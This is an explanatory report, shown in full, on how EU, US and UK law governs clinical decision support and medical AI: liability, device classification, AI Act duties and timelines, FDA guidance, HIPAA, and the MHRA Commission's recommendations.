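The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It does not cover discrimination or a breach of privacy alone, so a model that works less well for one group of patients creates no claim under the directive until someone suffers one of the covered harms.

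### Claims against hospitals in Europe

The directive does not cover a hospital that only uses a defective model, or a doctor who follows its advice. The woman's claim against them depends on national law, which will usually require her to prove fault. A second EU law would have helped her do this. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a record of the proposal's progress, the law would have let courts presume that an AI system had caused the damage, subject to rebuttal. Courts could also have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems.

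The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022. In February 2025 it announced plans to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", as Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports, and it formally withdrew it that October. The European Parliament's internal market committee had also called the directive premature and unnecessary.

Members of the European Parliament still disagree about whether AI needs new liability rules. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members called for such rules in an October 2026 debate. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. But the Act mainly regulates how companies build and use AI, and it gives an injured patient no general right to compensation.

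### Malpractice in the United States

American malpractice law comes mainly from state courts and statutes, so no single official text defines it. A patient generally must prove that the doctor failed to meet the standard of care and that this caused the injury. The standard is roughly what a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would have done in the circumstances. In the example, a court would ask whether such a doctor would have ordered an ultrasound despite the image reader's result, and following the software would not be a complete defence.

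Aiersilan distinguishes malpractice from vicarious liability, which makes a hospital answer for people who work on its behalf, and from product liability, which makes a manufacturer answer for a defective product. These boundaries are harder to draw when software and a doctor produce a diagnosis together.

Aiersilan cites research suggesting that a doctor could be liable both for following wrong AI advice and for failing to use an accurate tool that was available. As more doctors use a tool, courts may come to treat its use as part of the standard of care. A doctor who disagrees with the software would then need a good reason and should write it down.

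Aiersilan proposes that hospitals protect clinicians who override a flawed recommendation. A hospital could promise not to discipline them and to pay their legal costs, but its policy would not bind a court. The protection would also not help the doctor in the example, who followed the recommendation. His best defence might be evidence that the hospital never told him about the model's weakness in younger patients.

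## What does European Union law require, and what does it leave out?

Unlike liability law, which deals with harm that has already happened, four other EU laws set duties that apply earlier. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) covers the safety and performance of devices, the GDPR covers personal data, the AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems, and the European Health Data Space regulates the reuse of health records. Together they make fairness, privacy, accountability and robustness legal duties, although the most specific fairness duties do not apply to medical devices until 2028. They leave sustainability mostly to voluntary codes and standards.

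### When is decision support a medical device?

Software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring, predicting or treating a disease. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the *Snitem* case that this definition covers software that uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses. A prescription checker like the Shanghai hospital's would therefore have to comply with device law if a company sold it in Europe.

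Whether a tool counts as a medical device depends heavily on the manufacturer's stated purpose, so similar tools can be classified differently. A chatbot sold for general writing and research is not a medical device, even if a doctor asks it for a diagnosis. Chart summaries that a vendor describes as help with paperwork may also fall outside device law, although an incomplete summary is just as dangerous for a nurse to rely on either way.

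Rule 11 of the MDR sets the risk class of software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment.

| What those decisions may cause | Risk class |
|---|---|
| Death or an irreversible decline in health | III |
| A serious decline in health, or surgery | IIb |
| Anything less serious | IIa |

Most other software falls into class I, the lowest. CDS rarely does, because it is meant to inform decisions about patients. The boundaries between the higher classes are open to argument. A sepsis model could belong in class III because missed sepsis can kill, or in a lower class because the model only advises and a nurse may notice the patient's condition without it. The industry association Bitkom argues in *Medical Device Regulation MDR IVDR* that the rule often puts even low-risk digital products in too high a class.

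A notified body has to assess a device in class IIa or higher before the manufacturer can sell it. Notified bodies are independent organisations that member states authorise to check products. There were 51 for medical devices in December 2025, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025).

### How a device becomes a high-risk AI system

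Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by certain EU safety laws, including the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), and those laws must require an outside body to assess the product. The law firm Taylor Wessing concludes that the vast majority of AI-enabled medical devices, including decision support software, meet both conditions.

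Some CDS is not high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act. A dose checker that only applies rules written by people is a medical device but not an AI system, because the Act covers software that infers how to produce its output. A learned model in class I is also normally not high-risk under this article, because it does not need assessment by a notified body.

Software that hospitals develop for themselves may be a larger exception. The MDR lets a hospital make and use its own devices without a notified body if it meets certain conditions, including managing quality and justifying why no equivalent product on the market would do. On a plain reading, such a device does not meet the second condition in Article 6(1), so a hospital's own sepsis model could be exempt from the duties that apply to an identical model from a vendor. MedTech Europe's *MDR/IVDR Revision* (2026), a position paper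 from the manufacturers' trade association, includes decision support tools among the devices that hospitals make today.

### Why emergency triage is different

Annex III of the AI Act also lists uses that count as high-risk whether or not a notified body is involved. One entry covers systems that triage emergency patients, rank emergency calls or set priorities for sending ambulances. Another covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services, including healthcare. A European version of the American care-management algorithm might fall under that entry even if it were not a medical device.

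A public hospital will have to assess a listed system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, and any hospital that uses one will have to tell patients that it helps to make decisions about them. A patient who believes such a decision has harmed their health or rights will be able to demand an explanation of the system's role.

These duties do not extend to a system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. If triage software gave an emergency patient low priority, the patient could demand an explanation under the AI Act. The woman whose enlarged heart the image reader missed could not demand one, even though both systems influenced how quickly a patient received care.

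A triage tool that is a medical device also needs a notified body's assessment, and its developer would be wise to prepare for the earlier of the two deadlines.

### Which law covers which requirement?

In the table below, binding duties concern how an organisation builds or uses a system, and documentation duties require it to record or report something. Both kinds are compulsory. The AI Act dates shown apply to medical devices.

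| Requirement | Legal source | What it covers | Kind | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | AI Act, Article 10 | Representative data, checks for bias and measures against it | Binding | August 2028 |
| Fairness | GDPR, Article 5 | Fair use of personal data | Binding | Now |
| Privacy | GDPR, Articles 5, 9 and 32 | A lawful reason to use health data, no more data than necessary, and security | Binding | Now |
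| Privacy | GDPR, Article 35 | A written risk assessment before risky uses of data | Documentation | Now |
| Privacy | European Health Data Space | Permits and secure computing environments for reusing records | Binding | Mostly March 2029 |
| Accountability | AI Act, Article 12 | Automatic logs | Documentation | August 2028 |
| Accountability | AI Act, Article 14 | A design that lets people oversee and overrule the system | Binding | August 2028 |
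| Accountability | GDPR, Article 22 | Limits on fully automated decisions | Binding | Now |
| Accountability | MDR, Article 87 | Reports of serious incidents | Documentation | Now |
| Robustness | MDR, Annex I | Reliable performance and IT security | Binding | Now |
| Robustness | AI Act, Article 9 | Risk management throughout the system's life | Binding | August 2028 |
| Robustness | AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy, resistance to errors, and cybersecurity | Binding | August 2028 |
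| Sustainability | AI Act, Annex IV | A record of the computing resources used in development | Documentation | August 2028 |
| Sustainability | AI Act, Article 95 | Codes of conduct on environmental impact | Voluntary | No deadline |
| Sustainability | AI Act, Article 40 | Technical standards for reducing energy use | Voluntary | No deadline |

Article 10 is the most specific rule on fairness. Training and test data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom hospitals will use the system, and the provider must look for biases that could affect health or lead to discrimination. But the article sets no maximum gap in performance between groups. The invented deterioration model could comply despite its 10-point gap in sensitivity if its provider had examined the data and taken appropriate measures. The instructions for use must state, where appropriate, how well the system performs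 for specific groups, so the hospital should at least learn about the gap.

Article 14 requires a design that helps users stay aware of automation bias. In the trial in Pakistan, flawed advice misled even doctors trained in AI, which suggests that awareness is not enough. The article does not expressly require providers to test whether clinicians detect the system's errors, but a provider that took the problem seriously would do so.

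Article 15 covers poisoned training data, manipulated inputs and attacks on confidentiality. Confidentiality attacks presumably include membership inference, so a provider may have to protect patients' privacy as part of its duty on robustness. The article does not mention the conflicts that experiments have found, for example that training a model to resist manipulated inputs can make it reveal more about the patients in its training data.

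### Why sustainability is mostly voluntary

No EU law limits the energy that a clinical model may use. Article 95 of the AI Act encourages voluntary codes of conduct, which can cover ways to assess and reduce a system's environmental impact. Under Article 40, the European Commission must ask standards organisations to work on reducing the energy that high-risk systems use over their lifetime. Companies can normally show that they comply with the Act by following its official standards, but this gives them little incentive to follow a standard on energy, because there is no energy requirement to meet.

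EU law requires only limited documentation of energy use. A provider of a high-risk system must record the computing resources it used to develop, train and test the system, and must tell users what hardware the system needs. This information does not show how much electricity a hospital will use per patient. Developers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind many clinical assistants, must document known or estimated energy consumption and give it to regulators on request, but they do not have to give it to hospitals. Free and open-source models are mostly exempt.

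EU energy law also requires larger data centres to report their total energy consumption, but these totals don't show how much any one model uses. Medical device law has no energy rule for software. However, EU procurement law allows public hospitals to consider environmental costs when they compare bids.

### What applies now, and what comes later?

The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission had wanted to tie the new dates to the availability of technical standards, but the Council and the Parliament insisted on fixed dates, as Cuatrecasas explains. Companies can plan around fixed dates, but the duties could begin before the standards are ready.

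| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| Since May 2018 | The GDPR |
| Since May 2021 | The MDR (some older devices have until the end of 2027 or 2028) |
| Since February 2025 | The AI Act's first bans and its rule on staff knowledge of AI |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as emergency triage |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
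| March 2029 | Access to most kinds of health records through the European Health Data Space |

The delay for medical devices is one year. MedTech Europe (2026), reacting to the political agreement, gives the old date for devices as August 2026, but that was the date for listed uses.

Until 2028, CDS manufacturers still have to meet the MDR. They must show with clinical evidence that the device works as intended, pass a notified body's assessment where the device's class requires one, monitor the device's performance after sale and report serious incidents. The new product liability rules will also apply to new products. Device law requires evidence for the patients the manufacturer says the device is for, but it does not expressly require manufacturers to compare error rates between, say, ethnic groups.

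Hospitals must already comply with the GDPR, which requires a lawful reason for every use of patient data and usually a written risk assessment before they introduce an AI tool that processes many patients' records. They must also support their staff's knowledge of AI. According to Cuatrecasas, the Omnibus kept this duty but clarified that it does not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Fairness and privacy both have some legal protection now, but a hospital that mishandles records is much more likely to break a specific rule than one that never compares its model's results between groups.

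The transition rules also give vendors a reason not to improve their models. A vendor that lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling that type without meeting the high-risk duties until it makes a significant change to the design, which triggers all of them. Suppose a vendor launches an image reader in June 2028 and learns in 2030 that it misses enlarged hearts more often in young women. The vendor could warn hospitals and keep selling it, or redesign it and have to comply fully with the AI Act. Device law still requires action against unacceptable risks, but a smaller gap in accuracy could easily persist. Hospitals can reduce the problem by requiring compliance with the Act in their contracts, whatever the system's launch date.

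The AI Act as first adopted also set a final deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. It is unclear whether every public hospital counts as a public authority.

### Should device law replace most of the AI Act's duties?

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a reform of the MDR and the regulation on laboratory tests (IVDR). Part of the proposal would move both from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section B.

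The Omnibus has already moved machinery there. According to Cuatrecasas, AI in machines can still be high-risk, but the requirements on data, logs, oversight and robustness will apply to manufacturers through machinery law. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to adopt the detailed rules. The Parliament had wanted the same treatment for medical devices, but the final text limited it to machinery.

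MedTech Europe, an industry group, wants the AI Act's requirements written into device law, with one assessment and one set of authorities to receive incident reports. Its position paper points out that both laws cover matters such as risk management and quality management, and argues that the overlap causes inconsistencies and delays. As a precedent, it cites aviation, where the EU's safety agency integrates AI requirements into its existing framework.

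The paper also reports that about 60% of manufacturers see administrative burden and approval costs as the main barrier to bringing innovative devices to the EU, and that one in three gives the EU lower priority for a first approval. These figures reflect existing device law and don't include any burden from duplication with the AI Act, because the Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to devices.

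Manufacturers can already reduce the overlap by combining the paperwork and testing for both laws, as Article 8(2) of the AI Act allows. CPME (2026), the Standing Committee of European Doctors, points to this provision and wants to keep the current arrangement. According to Taylor Wessing, the May 2026 agreement on the Omnibus also lets the European Commission lift individual AI Act requirements where device law has equivalent ones. Until it does, manufacturers must meet both sets of requirements.

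Opponents of removing medical devices from the AI Act say that device law is not ready to replace it. TÜV AI.Lab's *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026) examined 12 EU product laws, found no AI-specific requirements in 11 of them, and concludes that removing these products from the AI Act would amount to deregulation. The count somewhat overstates the gap, since general rules on reliability and risk apply to AI devices too. The AI Act and the MDR therefore overlap most on robustness and least on fairness, where the MDR has no close equivalent of the Act's Article 10 rules on representative data and bias.

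MedTech Europe asks lawmakers to give the European Commission 12 months to write the AI Act's requirements into medical device law. The original proposal set no deadline, so those requirements could stop applying to devices under the AI Act years before device law contains an equivalent rule on bias.

Even with the deadline, the amendment would transfer only the requirements for the systems themselves. It would not transfer the AI Act's duties for hospitals, such as assigning competent staff to oversee a system and keeping its logs, because these are in a different part of the Act. The new permission to use ethnicity data to detect bias also appears not to apply under Section B. If lawmakers moved medical devices to Section B without preserving this permission, hospitals could lose it two or three years after gaining it.

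The proposal would also change device law in ways that affect CDS directly:

- Some software would move to a lower risk class.
- Notified bodies would check the technical files of fewer class IIa and IIb devices, relying on representative examples.
- Certificates would no longer expire after five years at most, though notified bodies would carry out periodic reviews.
- Manufacturers would have 30 days to report some serious incidents, up from 15.
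- Cybersecurity would become an explicit safety requirement, and manufacturers would have to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting.
- Where appropriate, manufacturers could agree on a plan for future changes with their notified body in advance.

The last two points could make CDS more robust, and advance agreement could help a vendor correct an unfair model sooner. The change in risk classes could matter more than it seems to. If a readmission score moved from class IIa to class I, it would no longer need an outside check by a notified body, so it would also stop being high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act. The Act's duties for high-risk systems would then no longer apply to it, even if medical devices stayed in Section A.

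In-house software raises a similar problem, because hospitals could transfer their own devices to other hospitals where this served patient safety or public health. A model built for one hospital's patients could then be used at others without an outside assessment. The Epic sepsis results show how much a model's performance can vary between sites. MedTech Europe wants hospitals to use an approved product whenever one exists, which would protect its members' sales as well as patients.

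The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, has campaigned against the reform. Its *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), published in September, warned against quietly taking medical devices out of the AI Act during the device reform. In an open letter with organisations of notified bodies, reported by ZWP online, the association predicted a massive drop in safety standards. Its managing director, Joachim Bühler, said authorities would often discover defects only after someone suspected a problem or people had been harmed.

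Testing companies earn money from the checks that the reform would reduce, and manufacturers would save money. GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), the association of Germany's statutory health insurers, also criticises the proposal. It calls the proposal a far-reaching reform rather than a technical fix, because it would change more than three quarters of the MDR's articles, and warns that it could affect patient safety and clinical evidence.

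The European Parliament's public health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the European Commission's proposal. On the day of the vote, the TÜV-Verband again warned that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could put patients at risk. This warning suggests that the committee kept the exemptions.

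The full Parliament had not voted by 5 December. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) had announced a parliamentary vote for December, though it may have meant only the committee vote. The Council must also agree to any change. For now, AI-enabled devices remain in Section A, and manufacturers should plan for August 2028.

### Data minimisation and representative data

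The GDPR limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose, while Article 10 of the AI Act requires data that represent the patients on whom a system will be used. The two rules are compatible if the developer explains why it needs the data. For example, a developer with only 100 ill patients from group B has too few for a precise calibration check, so it can justify asking more hospitals for records, but not collecting every detail in them.

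Deciding which details are necessary is harder when nobody yet knows what has gone wrong. The make of a scanner is irrelevant to a diagnosis, but an auditor may need it to check whether a model uses it as a shortcut. One solution is to plan the audit first, collect the extra details only for the audit and keep them out of the model, although this does not help with a fault that nobody thought to look for.

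The European Health Data Space should make it easier to find enough patients. From March 2029, hospitals and other holders of health data will have to make most kinds of records available for approved purposes, which include training and testing medical AI. National bodies will issue permits for this use, and developers will work in secure computing environments from which they may take only non-personal data. A developer may therefore have to show that a trained model is anonymous before taking it out of the environment. This could make private training more attractive, even though it reduces accuracy.

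Patients can opt out of this reuse without giving a reason, although member states may allow exceptions for some public purposes. Opting out protects privacy but can make the data less representative. Suppose 5% of the 9,000 patients in group A opt out, and 30% of the 1,000 patients in group B do, perhaps because they have had bad experiences with public authorities. Group B's share of the data falls from 10% to 7.6%, and the data include about 70 of its patients who deteriorate instead of 100. Developers will need to measure who is missing, and hospitals will need to explain how they use the data, because forcing patients to take part would be a poor response to distrust.

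### When a clinician merely follows the score

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, but for health data they generally require the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The article covers simple automated rules as well as AI. A clinician is clearly within the law if they consider a score along with the patient's symptoms and then decide.

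In the American care-management programme, nobody prompted doctors to consider patients whose scores fell below the lower cut-off, so in the EU such a patient could argue that software alone had denied them extra care.

A doctor's signature does not by itself exempt a decision from the EU's rule on automated decisions. According to guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, human involvement must be meaningful and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. Otherwise, the scoring company could avoid the rule by leaving the formal decision to the lender.

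It is uncertain how far this reasoning applies to clinical scores. Most scores only prompt a further examination, and a nurse who checks on a patient after an alert has not denied the patient anything. The risk is greater when a low score leads to no further examination. If a busy emergency department sends home everyone with a low score and a doctor merely confirms the discharge, the software has effectively made the decision.

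A hospital can look for this in its own records. If doctors agreed with the software in all of 500 cases, either the software was very accurate or nobody was really checking it. Recording a sample of doctors' opinions before they see the score would help the hospital tell which.

Meaningful human involvement also takes time and, as the trials of doctors working with AI showed, does not always improve decisions. If a model is very accurate, protecting patients' rights under Article 22 might therefore make a hospital's decisions less accurate. That loss is easier to justify for decisions that deny care than for every alert, because a patient who is denied care needs someone who can listen to an objection and change the outcome.

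## What do the United States and the United Kingdom require?

In the United States, whether clinicians can question a score also affects whether the software is regulated as a medical device. If they can check the basis of its advice for themselves, the software may fall outside device law, in which case the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not review it. The United Kingdom has no such exemption, but it lets many manufacturers classify their own software as low-risk, a practice it is now reconsidering.

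### When American CDS is not a medical device

In December 2016, Congress excluded some CDS from the legal definition of a medical device through the 21st Century Cures Act. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. Software must meet all four of these conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
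2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Software that reads medical images fails the first condition, even if it explains its results well. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but continuous glucose readings count as a pattern. Routine vital signs taken at separate times generally do not form a pattern. A deterioration score based on nurses' observations can therefore meet the first condition, but a score that analyses the continuous signal from a bedside monitor cannot.

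To meet the fourth condition, a vendor has to tell clinicians enough to reach their own conclusion. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends stating the intended use, the patient population and the inputs, and describing the algorithm in plain language. This is easy for a drug interaction alert, which can show the two drugs and the rule, but much harder for a machine learning model with hundreds of inputs, because no clinician can recalculate the score.

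The condition concerns what the software is meant to let clinicians do, so a vendor need not prove that clinicians catch its errors. Software can let clinicians review its advice and still mislead them, as the AI answers with sources did in the experiment by Chanda and colleagues.

### Risk scores and language models under the 2026 guidance

The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the 29 January version. The guidance is not binding, but it describes when the FDA intends to enforce the law. The 2022 version treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA now does not intend to enforce device rules for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

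| Software on which the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | Variant that it would still oversee |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a specific antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
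| Summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a specific diagnosis | Also analyses the image, or uses information that nobody can trace to accepted sources |

A long-term heart risk score can therefore reach hospitals without FDA review. A sepsis or deterioration model predicts an emergency within hours, so it resembles the 24-hour variant and is probably still a device. It is less clear whether a 30-day readmission score is a device.

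Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* suggests that some of the new examples could affect the use of language models for summaries. The radiology example allows a model to propose a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings, provided its information comes from well-understood and accepted sources. A vendor could show this more easily for a model that answers only from named guidelines than for one that draws on everything in its training data. The clinician must also be able to review the basis for the answer, but a language model's explanation may not reflect how it reached that answer.

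Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the FDA softened its position on single recommendations but kept its overall approach. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* describes a significant shift and reports that on 7 January the FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software.

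Vendors have less legal security under the new policy than they might expect. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* explains that software that gives a single recommendation still fails the third condition, so it is legally a device on which the FDA has chosen not to enforce the rules. The agency adopted this policy without seeking public comment, according to the National Law Review, and could reverse it just as quickly. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) adds that the FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate", so vendors must judge whether a patient has only one suitable option.

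### Other federal rules

Several other federal rules apply to CDS, some of them whether or not the software is a device.

| Requirement | Main source | Who must comply | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | HIPAA | Hospitals, insurers and their contractors | In force; stricter security rules proposed in January 2025 |
| Fairness | Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act | Health programmes that receive federal money | Main duties on decision support began in May 2025 |
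| Accountability | Health IT certification rules | Developers of certified record systems | Disclosure duties began in January 2025; repeal proposed in December 2025 |
| Accountability | FDA incident reporting | Manufacturers and hospitals, for devices only | In force |
| Robustness | FDA review and update plans | Device manufacturers | In force; update plans are voluntary |
| Sustainability | None | Nobody | No federal duty specific to clinical AI |

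HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, lets a hospital use patients' records for treatment and for running and improving its services without their consent. That permission would normally cover an audit of a model's error rates. HIPAA does not give ethnic origin the extra protection that EU law does, so an American hospital that has recorded its patients' ethnicity can use that data in an audit more easily than an EU hospital can. A vendor that handles records on the hospital's behalf must sign a contract to protect them.

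Records fall outside HIPAA once the hospital has de-identified them, for example by removing 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and exact dates. A chest X-ray could pass this test even though software can match it to another X-ray of the same person. HIPAA has no specific rule on when a trained model counts as patient information. The changes to HIPAA proposed in January 2025 would require measures such as encryption, which protect stored records but do not limit what someone could learn about patients from a model's answers.

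Section 1557 prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. A 2024 rule applies this to "patient care decision support tools", which include paper scoring forms as well as AI. Since 1 May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of these characteristics as inputs and reduce the risk of discrimination from them.

The rule sets no maximum subgroup gap, and the duty to identify tools depends on their inputs. The care-management algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race, so the duty would have given a hospital little reason to check it for racial bias, even if another input, such as age or sex, brought it under the rule. The general ban on discrimination applies to such an algorithm, but someone has to discover the bias first. Enforcement is also uncertain, because an April 2025 executive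 order told federal agencies to give it low priority when a practice has unequal effects without discriminatory intent. Most unfairness in CDS is of this kind.

The health IT rules require developers of certified record systems to tell users how they built the predictive tools they supply. Developers must provide 31 items of information, including details of the training data, known risks, the approach to fairness and any external test results. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified systems to avoid cuts to their Medicare payments. The requirement does not cover tools that hospitals buy separately from other companies, and most American hospitals that use predictive AI have such tools.

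In December 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services proposed removing these disclosure duties as part of a wider cut to certification rules. Hospitals can protect themselves by requiring the same disclosures in their contracts, which would also cover the other vendors.

For robustness, a law of December 2022 lets the FDA approve a plan for future changes to a device. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. Once the plan is approved, it can make those changes without a new application. For example, a plan might let the developer of an image reader retrain it for a new scanner if sensitivity does not fall in any age group. A plan cannot address a fault nobody foresaw, such as a badly chosen outcome for the model to predict.

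Software that meets the four conditions needs no FDA review, so no federal agency has to check its accuracy before a hospital uses it. The FDA's requirement to report deaths and serious injuries does not apply to it either. A patient harmed by such software must rely mainly on state malpractice and product liability law.

### What FDA-cleared devices disclose

The public learns little about most of the five requirements, even for software that the FDA reviews. In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence on the six FUTURE-AI principles in 1,105 summaries, from 2021 to 2025, that the FDA published when it cleared AI-enabled devices. Karim Lekadir, who led the FUTURE-AI guideline, co-wrote the study.

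A program first searched the summaries for words such as "bias", "robustness" and "traceability". Seven researchers then read each passage and decided whether it contained real evidence or only a passing mention. For fairness, a comparison of results between patient groups was enough. The team met weekly to discuss doubtful cases and also checked summaries in which the program had found no keywords.

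The team excluded 586 summaries for lack of relevant evidence and calculated its percentages from the other 519, which makes reporting look more common than it was. The last column below shows the shares of all 1,105 summaries, assuming the excluded ones had no relevant evidence.

| Principle | Summaries with evidence | Share of the 519 | Share of all 1,105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 299 | 57.6% | 27% |
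| Universality (works across sites and equipment) | 174 | 33.5% | 16% |
| Usability | 136 | 26.2% | 12% |
| Fairness | 130 | 25.0% | 12% |
| Traceability | 43 | 8.3% | 4% |
| Explainability | 18 | 3.5% | 2% |

No summary covered all six principles, and 128 of the 519 covered none. Reporting on fairness rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025, while reporting on usability fell from 36.2% to 16.2%. Privacy and sustainability are not among the six principles, so the study did not measure them.

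A missing result does not prove that the manufacturer skipped the test, because Salih and colleagues saw only the public summary and not the much longer confidential application that manufacturers send to the FDA. A company may have compared men and women and reported the figures only in the application. The yes-or-no scoring can also overstate how well a product was tested, because it counts a weak comparison of two patient groups the same as a careful analysis of ten.

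An unpublished test, however, is of little use to a hospital choosing between two image readers. The hospital should ask both vendors for their results by patient group and treat a refusal as a reason to run its own test or buy another product.

### Should academic hospitals have their own rules?

Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, proposed in *JAMA Health Forum* that Congress create a separate regulatory framework for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that he argues for regulating these models, but not under the rules for commercial devices. Three experts whom RAPS interviewed supported the plan.

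There are good reasons to have separate rules for models that hospitals build themselves. A teaching hospital can build a model for its own patients, test it on them and correct it within weeks. An FDA application designed for a company with thousands of customers could cost more than such a model is worth, and the hospital might then keep using a worse commercial product. But with no rules, patients would depend entirely on the hospital's diligence.

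But a missed case of sepsis does the same harm whoever built the model. A hospital that reviews its own work has a conflict of interest, particularly if the developers are senior doctors or the hospital hopes to sell the model later. Lighter rules for hospital-built models could also leave a patient at a teaching hospital with less outside protection than a patient with the same condition elsewhere. A framework could reduce these problems by requiring an independent review, published results for each patient group and a full FDA application before any other hospital uses the model. It would do little for smaller hospitals, which often lack the staff to build or test a model.

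### The United Kingdom's planned reform

British device law dates from 2002, long before hospitals widely used machine learning. HTN's *Government accepts 15 recommendations on the regulation of AI* (2025) reports the government's view that the law's general safety requirements already cover bias and poor performance on new kinds of patients, and that manufacturers must document how they meet these requirements. British data protection law remains close to the GDPR, and the Equality Act 2010 requires public hospitals to consider how their decisions affect different groups.

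The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the British regulator, set up a National Commission in September 2025 to advise on new rules. The Commission gathered views from more than 12,000 people and published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that 73% of respondents in its research thought the current rules were not enough to ensure safety and performance.

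On fairness, the Commission wants regulators to treat health equity as a critical part of safety and performance. A model that misses far more emergencies in one group could then count as unsafe even if it performed well on average. In the foreword to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), the Commission's leaders ask readers to judge every recommendation by its effect on everyone, not only the majority.

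Many of the recommendations concern accountability. The Commission wants contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers to state who controls which risks, so that frontline staff do not carry the whole burden. It also recommends access to redress for patients after substandard care and fines for manufacturers who break the law. Robinson's *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare* (2026) adds that the MHRA should be able to identify which AI devices, and which versions of them, are in use. The public would be able to look up safety information about individual devices, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026).

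For robustness, the Commission recommends monitoring devices throughout their working life. New models could start under close supervision and receive fuller authorisation if they perform well. Manufacturers could also get approval for future changes in advance. Early access would expose the first patients to models with less evidence behind them. The hospitals best prepared to supervise such models may be large teaching hospitals, whose results might not hold elsewhere.

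Privacy and sustainability are less prominent, as none of the four headline proposals in the MHRA's announcement is about protecting patient data or saving energy. Yet HTN reports that 61% of respondents doubted that the current rules deal effectively with data governance and privacy, and lifelong monitoring would require hospitals to link more predictions to patients' outcomes.

The UK government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, in the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). Acceptance does not change the law by itself. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reports that the MHRA promised to publish draft guidance on updates by December 2026 and to consult in 2027 on which AI products count as devices and which risk class they belong in. The MHRA has also opened the third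 phase of AI Airlock, a programme for testing regulatory methods, to study how to monitor devices after sale.

Much will depend on hospitals as well as the regulator. Jennifer Dixon heads the Health Foundation, the Commission's research partner. She said the real test was whether the NHS had the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale now needed.

### One tool under three legal systems

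Suppose a company sells a learned model that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease from ordinary health records. In the United States, it could probably sell the model without FDA review. In the EU, the model would normally fall in class IIa or higher, so a notified body would have to assess it. From August 2028, it would also be a high-risk AI system there. In Britain, the company might be able to declare the model class I and register it without outside assessment. The Commission found that many AI products reach the market this way and that some may need more scrutiny.

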